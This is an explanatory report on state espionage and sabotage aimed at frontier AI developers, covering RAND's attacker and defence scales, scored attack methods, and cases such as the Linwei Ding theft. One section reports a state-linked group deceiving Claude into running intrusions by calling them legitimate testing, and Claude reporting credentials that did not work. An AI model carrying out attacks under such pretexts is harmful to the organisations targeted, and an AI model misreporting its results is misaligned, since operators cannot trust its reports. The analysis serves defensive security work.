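# Foreign espionage and sabotage against frontier AI developers, and the "super-security" proposed to stop them

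## What is "super-security", and what is it meant to protect?

"Super-security" means protecting AI development well enough to defeat a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. It concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who spells it "supersecurity". In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do, could arrive as soon as 2027. One chapter argues that foreign spies will steal the results unless American companies and the American government change course. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's broader thesis, which gave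 him a financial interest in it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits the essay with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI out of Silicon Valley and into the mainstream.

### What a rival could steal, and what it could damage

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, stored in a file that anyone with enough hardware can run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND singled out the weights because they embody everything that went into making the model: the data, the research and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense, but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). He also needs the model's architecture, the layout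 of the network before training, which the structure of the weights may reveal. He can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions. Defenders are helped by the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes, making a copy easier to notice or block on its way out, and by the fact that most employees can use a model without reading the file.

Algorithmic insights are unpublished methods and know-how that make AI models better, or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes in this category network designs, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival who had obtained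 that technique before its publication would still have needed chips, data and engineers to train a model, but could have used the technique to improve every language model it trained from then on. The same insight may also exist in several places at once, such as in code, in a document and in the memory of a researcher who could explain it in conversation.

Theft of either asset is espionage. The thief takes a copy, so the owner still has the original and may never notice. Sabotage is the deliberate corruption, delay or destruction of a model, its training or the facilities it needs, and the saboteur may gain nothing beyond the other side's loss. Information security, as usually defined, covers both. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, quotes the definition of the US standards agency NIST, which includes unauthorised access and disclosure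 as well as "disruption, modification, or destruction". Security engineers say a model has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, so corrupted training data would harm its integrity. They use "availability" to mean that the computing a model depends on works when people need it, which a disabled power supply would prevent.

The published work focuses mainly on theft rather than sabotage. Aschenbrenner's threat model names two assets, weights and "algorithmic secrets", and the threat to both is that someone copies them. RAND's 2024 report excludes integrity and availability, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss them only where they affect confidentiality. Some defences against spies, such as close scrutiny of hardware suppliers, would also hinder saboteurs, but isolating a network does not protect the power line that feeds it.

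### The argument of June 2024

Aschenbrenner's case has four premises, and they are not equally well supported.

He begins with military power. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, holds that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they would build better systems, which would in turn build better ones (an "intelligence explosion"). The resulting systems would then speed up every other science, including weapons research. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he puts the interval between AGI and vastly superhuman systems at about a year. Much of the argument depends on the premise that superintelligence would be decisive, which is also the hardest premise to check, because nobody has seen a superintelligence or a contest that one decided.

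Next, rival governments will come to see AI in the same way. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese leadership probably had not yet done so, and he called this the "saving grace" of a bad situation. Ladish and Heim had already pointed out that espionage depends on how states perceive AI. Governments that overlook a real advantage will not send spies, but those that wrongly believe AI is decisive will, so the forecast of espionage could come true even if the claim about military power is false. The case for paying for super-security would then be weaker, because the damage from a theft depends on how valuable AI actually is.

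Once governments are convinced, he expects every intelligence service in the world to make AI its first priority. He expects China's effort alone to involve billions of dollars, thousands of employees and, at the extreme, special-operations teams. His evidence is a list of past attacks by states and less capable attackers, including taking over iPhones using only a phone number and copying 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. The list is good evidence of what attackers can do, but his conclusion that intelligence services would use these abilities at full strength against AI companies depends on governments coming to believe what he expects them to believe.

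The last premise is that the companies guard their work like start-ups. According to his June 2024 account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few internal barriers, and some were circulating at San Francisco parties. He could cite Google DeepMind's published security framework, which he read as placing the company at the lowest level. Much of the rest is a recent insider's testimony, mixed with rumour.

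Aschenbrenner worries most that a Chinese intelligence service will steal the weights of an American model that can do the work of its developer's own researchers, just as the developer is about to put it to use. China could then run copies on its own chips, set them to work on AI research and start its own intelligence explosion, even if its developers had been far behind the day before. The United States would lose its lead, and with it the time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a developer with a lead of one to two years could stop for an extra six months to make its systems safe, but one with a lead of one to two months could not. China would need a great deal of computing power for this, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will have enough, and thinks it may well be able to build more data centres than the United States. If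 China has too little, stolen weights would narrow the American lead but might not eliminate it.

He worries about terrorist groups as well as rival states. A group that had a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use the model for whatever it liked. Security would also be a first line of defence against an AI system that does not do what its makers want, because they could build and test it on machines with no outside connection.

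He treats protecting insights as more urgent than protecting weights. He writes that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not have helped China much, and that the weights that matter are those of a future AGI. But researchers are working out the methods for that system now, and once a rival has learned them, the loss is permanent. He therefore argues that insights need the strongest protection years before weights do. He still wanted a crash programme on weight security to begin at once, because new hardware and data-centre designs take years to develop.

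He also estimates the value of insights. If better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, the savings over four years compound to 10^(0.5 × 4), or a factor of 100. On this basis he reckons that the secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, whereas US export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' costs perhaps threefold. The yearly rate is reasonable, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain a year. But the rate is weaker evidence of what a secret is worth, because it covers progress across the whole field, and for most of that period, as Aschenbrenner says himself, researchers published nearly everything. What a company gains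 by keeping an idea to itself depends on how long rivals would take to find it on their own, which according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues may be weeks or years.

He answers the objection that strict security would slow American research by arguing that it is better to keep a lead while moving at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose the lead entirely. The figures are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that without the measures everything would be stolen at once. But he identifies a real incentive problem, because a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, even if the country would be better off if every company accepted it.

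### The measures he proposes

Aschenbrenner says that he cannot give a proper specification, and refers readers to RAND's report on weights as the best public source. What he offers is a sample of what protection against a leading state would involve:

- Data centres for training have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, and physical security to match the most secure military bases.
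- Data centres for inference, where finished models do their work, get the same protection, because they hold the same weights and will probably be much larger.
- Hardware encryption keeps the weights unreadable to the machine that hosts the chip (confidential computing), though he warns against relying on it alone, since attackers regularly find ways round it.
- All research staff work in a SCIF, a room or building constructed to US government standards for handling the most sensitive secrets.
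- Employees undergo extreme vetting and then constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave, and know only the part of the work that their job requires.
- Several people must sign off before any code runs.
- The developer strictly limits its dependence on outside software and services.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, or a body like it keeps attacking the defences to find weaknesses.

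He did not expect companies to do all of this in 2024. They could start with the practices of secretive trading firms, where employees could reveal the firm's edge in an hour's conversation but mostly don't, and then tighten security as foreign efforts grew. He thought companies would need government help to carry out the full list, and cited an unnamed security expert who expected even a complete private crash programme to fail.

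### Where super-security falls on RAND's scales

RAND's May 2024 report offers a more exact standard than "state-proof", using two matching scales. The operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, grades attacks by the people, time and money behind them. The security level scale, SL1 to SL5, grades defences by which of those attacks they should stop.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Approximate size of the operation | Standard for the defence (SL) |
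|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely thwart these attempts |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely thwart most of them |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | Can likely thwart them |
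| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Can likely thwart most of them |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

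Super-security belongs at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, since the attacker Aschenbrenner describes, with billions of dollars and thousands of employees, is if anything larger than OC5. Even at that level, as the last column shows, RAND promises only a defence that could plausibly be claimed to work.

The OC scale grades operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. Whether a developer needs SL5 or could manage with SL4 therefore depends on whether it is one of those targets, and so on Aschenbrenner's premise about what rival governments will come to believe. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, similarly argued in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a project needs SL5 only if it is so strategic that keeping out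 top-priority state operations is critical.

Both scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed more than thirty specialists, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that adopted everything on RAND's list for SL5 would meet the experts' estimate of the minimum needed, but would have no proof that its defences would work.

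Nevo also disagrees with part of Aschenbrenner's list. He told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", since most of a company's work does not require reading the weights of the full model. They disagree largely because Nevo was talking about protecting weights, which a small group can look after, while Aschenbrenner wants to protect insights as well. For work on the most sensitive insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, would also require approved secure locations and forbid working from home.

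In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Part of that assessment may be out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models under very strict isolation and says it can be built now with proven technologies. It is still a design, and the paper recommends prototypes. Its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for most commercial uses.

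Aschenbrenner's firmest dated forecast was that key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended by June 2026. His suggestion that AGI might arrive in 2027 is still open, as is the prediction in *IV. The Project* that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leak forecast is hard to check because he named only broad areas of research, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Two years without a confirmed theft would therefore not refute him. The available evidence is the known cases and the state of the companies' defences, both discussed below.

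## What could a leading intelligence service do to an AI company?

RAND's experts estimated in 2024 that a leading intelligence service, working at full strength, would have a better than 80 per cent chance of success with each of just over half of the known methods of attack against an ordinary technology company. But they disagreed most about this kind of attacker, so their estimates need checking against publicly known operations.

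### The attacker in numbers

RAND assumes an OC5 operation has about 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, compared with 100 people and $10 million at OC4 and ten people and $1 million at OC3. State-level attackers, at OC4 and OC5, can rely on their governments for legal cover and to intercept communications. Only OC5 attackers can also draw on secret expertise and on access that their state has developed over decades.

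Staff and budget both increase tenfold from OC3 to OC4, so spending stays at about $100,000 per person. At OC5 it rises to $1 million. Much of the increase pays for work useful against only one target, since RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to each organisation they attack. Even these budgets understate what a state can do. A private analyst might estimate that a tool for exploiting a web browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a service that already owns the tool pays little to use it again.

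RAND offers some evidence that states work on this scale. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, though he was addressing the congressional subcommittee that sets the FBI's budget. One billion-dollar operation would use more than a quarter of the $3.7 billion, which fits RAND's view that even the strongest states run only a few such operations.

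*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security engineers from AI companies, sets out defences against the same attacker. It takes the attacker's profile from RAND, so it is not independent evidence for that profile. It explains that a state might spend so much on one company because a developer close to automating AI research would hold models that a rival wants to acquire, or at least wants nobody else to have.

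### Thirty-eight methods, scored by attacker

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines by exploiting flaws in its software, including "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. They can log in with credentials that they found exposed or tricked employees into revealing. They can attack the system that checks credentials, or they can bypass it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the data.

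A fifth category is specific to AI and includes tampering with the machine-learning software that developers share and reconstructing a model from its answers. The sixth covers reaching isolated or protected data and networks through wiretaps, methods of crossing an air gap, and emanations (the electromagnetic, acoustic or power signals that a device gives off). The seventh is physical access, which ranges from access to a laptop left off-site to an armed break-in. The eighth is the supply chain of outside products and services. The last is human intelligence, which means bribing or extorting people or planting a job candidate.

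RAND found real cases for the vast majority of these methods. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts testified to non-public cases, which outsiders cannot check.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that set out the OC scale, scores 38 methods for each of the five attackers. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The table shows 23 of the methods.

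| Category | Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Finding a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | A ready supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Credentials | Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Access-control system | Flaws in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secret material that undermines it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
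| Going round the controls | Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific | Tampering with machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Reconstructing a model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Side channels, including emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
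| Physical access | Devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Getting past entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Seizure of the site by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
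| | Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Access the organisation has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These are the chances that a method brings the attacker closer to the weights, which is how RAND defines success, not the chances of stealing a model. A theft normally takes several such steps. If an attacker needs three steps in a row, each with an independent 80 per cent chance, all three succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the odds. A method with a 30 per cent chance succeeds at least once in five independent attempts about 83 per cent of the time, and the leading services can make many attempts.

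RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the basic protection of SL1. The exception was for methods meant to defeat a particular defence, such as an air gap, where the experts assumed that the victim had that defence. Attacks on a developer with better protection should be less likely to succeed, but RAND does not estimate how much less likely.

An OC3 attacker has a better than 60 per cent chance of succeeding with 13 of the 38 methods, an OC4 attacker with 18 and an OC5 attacker with 29. Only six methods score two points higher for OC5 than for OC4: crossing an air gap, getting past entry controls, an armed break-in, planting a job candidate, leverage over the organisation, and access that the organisation has approved. None of the six exploits a software flaw, because a standard state operation (OC4) already scores 4 or 5 on all the methods that do.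 On these estimates, a company that goes from being a routine target of a foreign service to a top priority should worry mainly about its staff, its buildings and its isolated networks.

### How the experts arrived at the scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two who studied insider threats. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores in later rounds, and debated them in workshops.

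Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND had asked them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may reflect either agreement or lack of attention. RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and it overruled experts who called a method infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise.

The experts mostly agreed on the four categories of ordinary intrusion. They disagreed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and hard-to-reach networks, and especially on side channels and ready supplies of zero-days. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level attackers, OC4 and OC5. All six methods that set OC5 apart are in the disputed categories, so the claim that a top-priority operation is different in kind depends on the estimates in the table that the experts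 agreed on least.

The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research ideas agreed, putting human intelligence (spying through people) first among the threats.

RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because capable services probably have methods that outsiders haven't discovered. The scores may also be too low for a company whose own government spies on it, since RAND assumed the attacker was a foreign service that had to work unnoticed.

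### Five operations on the public record

The closest precedent for stealing a decisive technology is the Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence had several sources at Los Alamos, the isolated laboratory that designed the weapon. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were both communists who volunteered. Hall made contact in November 1944, and his material on the bomb's design added to and confirmed what Fuchs supplied. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, a Los Alamos publication, Gibson (2025) writes that this bomb was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki and that Fuchs, Hall and the machinist David Greenglass "enabled the Soviet success".

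The similarity is good evidence that the Soviet Union used stolen designs, but it does not show how long Soviet physicists would have needed without them. The theft did not depend on a billion-dollar operation, since the best sources volunteered. Its clearest lesson is that guards and secrecy may fail against trusted people with convictions of their own. American security officers caught 1,500 people, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve*, but nearly all were guilty of minor slips, and the real spies went unsuspected. The FBI learned about Hall only in the early 1950s, and the government did not prosecute him because a trial would have exposed VENONA, its secret programme for reading Soviet messages. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A spy among the trees* reports that historians confirmed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in September 2019.

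Security researchers discovered the computer worm **Stuxnet** in 2010. It had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and it made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Analysts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it, so the best evidence is the worm's code.

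Stuxnet is strong evidence that a top-priority operation can cross an air gap, which is consistent with RAND's score of 4 for OC5. But that operation only had to get a small program in, while a thief of model weights has to get terabytes out. Getting a short description of a research idea out would be much easier. The worm also spread to computers far from Natanz, which is how outsiders found it.

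**SolarWinds.** In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers of its maker, SolarWinds, received the update. The SVR followed up on only a small fraction of them. In February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The operation went unnoticed for most of 2020, until the security firm FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools.

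The case supports the top score that RAND gives OC4 attackers for compromising a supplier. Customers let the intruders in by following standard security advice to keep their software up to date. But the hidden code needed an internet connection to receive further commands, so an isolated network could have installed the same update and stayed out of the SVR's reach.

Two intelligence services broke into Microsoft within a year. In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at the US State and Commerce Departments, among other organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had guessed the password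 of an old test account that lacked two-factor authentication, then read the email of senior executives and security staff. In March it reported that the intruders had also reached some of its source code.

Both services took things that are small and easy to move, so neither case shows that they could have copied a large model. The cases do show that a standard state operation can breach a rich company that sells security products through an overlooked account. The 2023 theft can also be compared with the table, where RAND gives an OC4 attacker only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting secret material of this kind. One success does not refute that estimate, but services that try often will sometimes succeed with unlikely methods.

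In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the files on people vetted for government work, announced that intruders had copied the records of 21.5 million people. American officials named China as the leading suspect, and China denied it. In 2016 the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee blamed the agency for neglecting basic precautions, so the theft is better evidence of the thief's ambition than of its technical skill. The theft matters because applicants for a clearance list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which is what an intelligence service needs to decide whom to bribe or threaten. Public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone has used the files this way, but they help explain what RAND means by access developed over decades.

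Of these operations, only Stuxnet and the atomic espionage clearly had the priority that defines OC5. The others look like standard work by large services, much of which is routine. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group whose websites the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group had operated since May 2018 for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, and the intrusions linked to it included some at US Energy Department laboratories in September 2024. Public cases are thus plentiful for OC4 and scarce for OC5. OC5 operations may be rare, or they may seldom come to light. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because Seborer's spying was not made public for seventy years.

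### What AI adds on each side

RAND's scale counts specialists and their time, and AI can now supply some of that expertise and labour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had got into a few. The operators had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also reported obtaining credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders have not been able to verify Anthropic's figures.

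A later case has slightly better support. Lee reports that Dream, an Israeli security firm, found a tool built from two freely available agent frameworks (software that lets an AI model carry out tasks by itself). Over four days in July 2026, up to eight agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say where it came from. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but it sells protection against such attacks and could not tell which model the attackers had used. Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double the volume of their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malicious code.

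Controlled tests give a cleaner measure of ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI also estimated that a human expert would need less than a working week for the same attack, which is well within the time RAND allows a single OC2 hacker. The result therefore does not show that an AI model can match an intelligence service. However, anyone with access to such a model can now run many of these attacks at once without hiring experts.

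Intelligence services below the top rank probably gain the most from AI. A state with ten good hackers could use it for much of the digital work that RAND's scale assigns to a team of 100. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very fast, including the deception of employees and all five AI-specific methods. It did not mark the search for zero-days. It scored OC3 attackers 2 and OC4 attackers 4 on having a ready supply of these flaws, a gap that could close quickly if models become good at finding them. But a model cannot get a spy hired as a researcher or force its way into a data centre, and methods of that kind account for most of the difference between OC4 and OC5. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of attackers with OC4 strength in digital operations more than the number that can mount an OC5 operation.

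Defenders have the same tools and some advantages in using them. A software maker has its own source code and can look for flaws before it releases a product. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US government research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI can also search a company's activity logs, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign. They could detect the campaign and close the accounts because it ran on Anthropic's own service. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no supplier can see what they are doing with it.

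A fix also protects only those who install it. Exploiting flaws that already have a fix is among the easiest methods in RAND's table, with a score of 4 even for an OC2 hacker working alone. AI can also speed up these attacks, since a published fix shows where the flaw was. A developer that installs fixes within hours could end up safer than before, while one that takes weeks would probably be less safe.

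## What has been taken from AI companies so far?

As of late October 2026, no court, government agency or company had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights. But an engineer at Google copied thousands of pages about the company's AI data centres, and a hacker read internal discussions at OpenAI. American companies and agencies also accuse Chinese developers of training models on the answers of American models. Only the Google case has gone to a criminal trial. The judge upheld the conviction for theft but rejected the charge that tied the theft to the Chinese state.

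### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential files about how they work. In March 2024, prosecutors alleged that he copied these files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. He allegedly evaded the software Google used to detect confidential data leaving the company by pasting material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF and uploading them to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

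The first indictment cited more than 500 files. By February 2025 the figure had risen to more than 1,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. At trial, prosecutors instead cited a total of more than 2,000 pages.

The jury found that the files contained trade secrets about the hardware and software used to train and run large models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The secrets did not include a trained model. They are closest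 to algorithmic insights, and a thief would still need the chips or a factory able to make them.

In June 2022, while the copying was going on, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

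Google discovered the main theft late, and largely because Ding had promoted himself in public. According to the 2024 indictment, the company's investigators questioned him on 8 December 2023 about a smaller batch of files he had uploaded from China a few days earlier. He told them he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. Google searched his network history only after learning, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, some 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last. An employee working for an intelligence service would have had no reason to pitch to investors, and might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

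In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that prosecutors had not shown he meant to use them for his company or for China.

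Unlike trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

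Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts in August 2026, partly because of timing. The copying at issue took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the talent application dates from late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that by then Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

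On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard sentencing range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic and brazen" theft. NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500.

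The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft to impose sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said China's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions require far less proof than a criminal conviction, so they do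 not settle the questions the trial left open.

Unless the appeal succeeds, Ding's case is weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction that foreign intelligence services will target AI companies, since nobody has shown that a service recruited or directed him. It is much better evidence about the companies' defences. He had no team and used only a standard laptop and the access that came with his job, which puts him with the insiders at OC3 on RAND's scale. The difference between a Chinese company and the Chinese state was decisive in court, but it would matter less to Google if the state later obtained the files from the company.

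### The breach of OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people who knew of the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not inform the FBI or the public, because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners, by their account, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. That belief may well be right, but it was the company's own judgment, which an FBI investigation could have tested.

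The loss could have been serious even though the forum held no customer data. Researchers who discuss unfinished work may describe a method well enough for a competent rival to try it, so such a forum can reveal algorithmic insights even if it contains no code. It is not publicly known which discussions the hacker read or what became of them.

According to OpenAI, Aschenbrenner joined the company after it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it. He later sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, saying he had leaked information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. The company also disputed his description of its security, including his account of this incident.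 He knew the company well, but he was in open conflict with it when he published his essay alleging lax security about two months after he left.

### Other cases with a possible link to a state

In October 2024, OpenAI also reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of operating from China, had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the messages to work addresses before anyone saw them. In May 2024, the security firm Proofpoint had described a related campaign aimed at fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with a single American AI organisation. So someone, plausibly acting for a state, was targeting an AI developer's staff by mid-2024. The tools were ordinary, and a leading intelligence service at full strength would presumably have used better ones.

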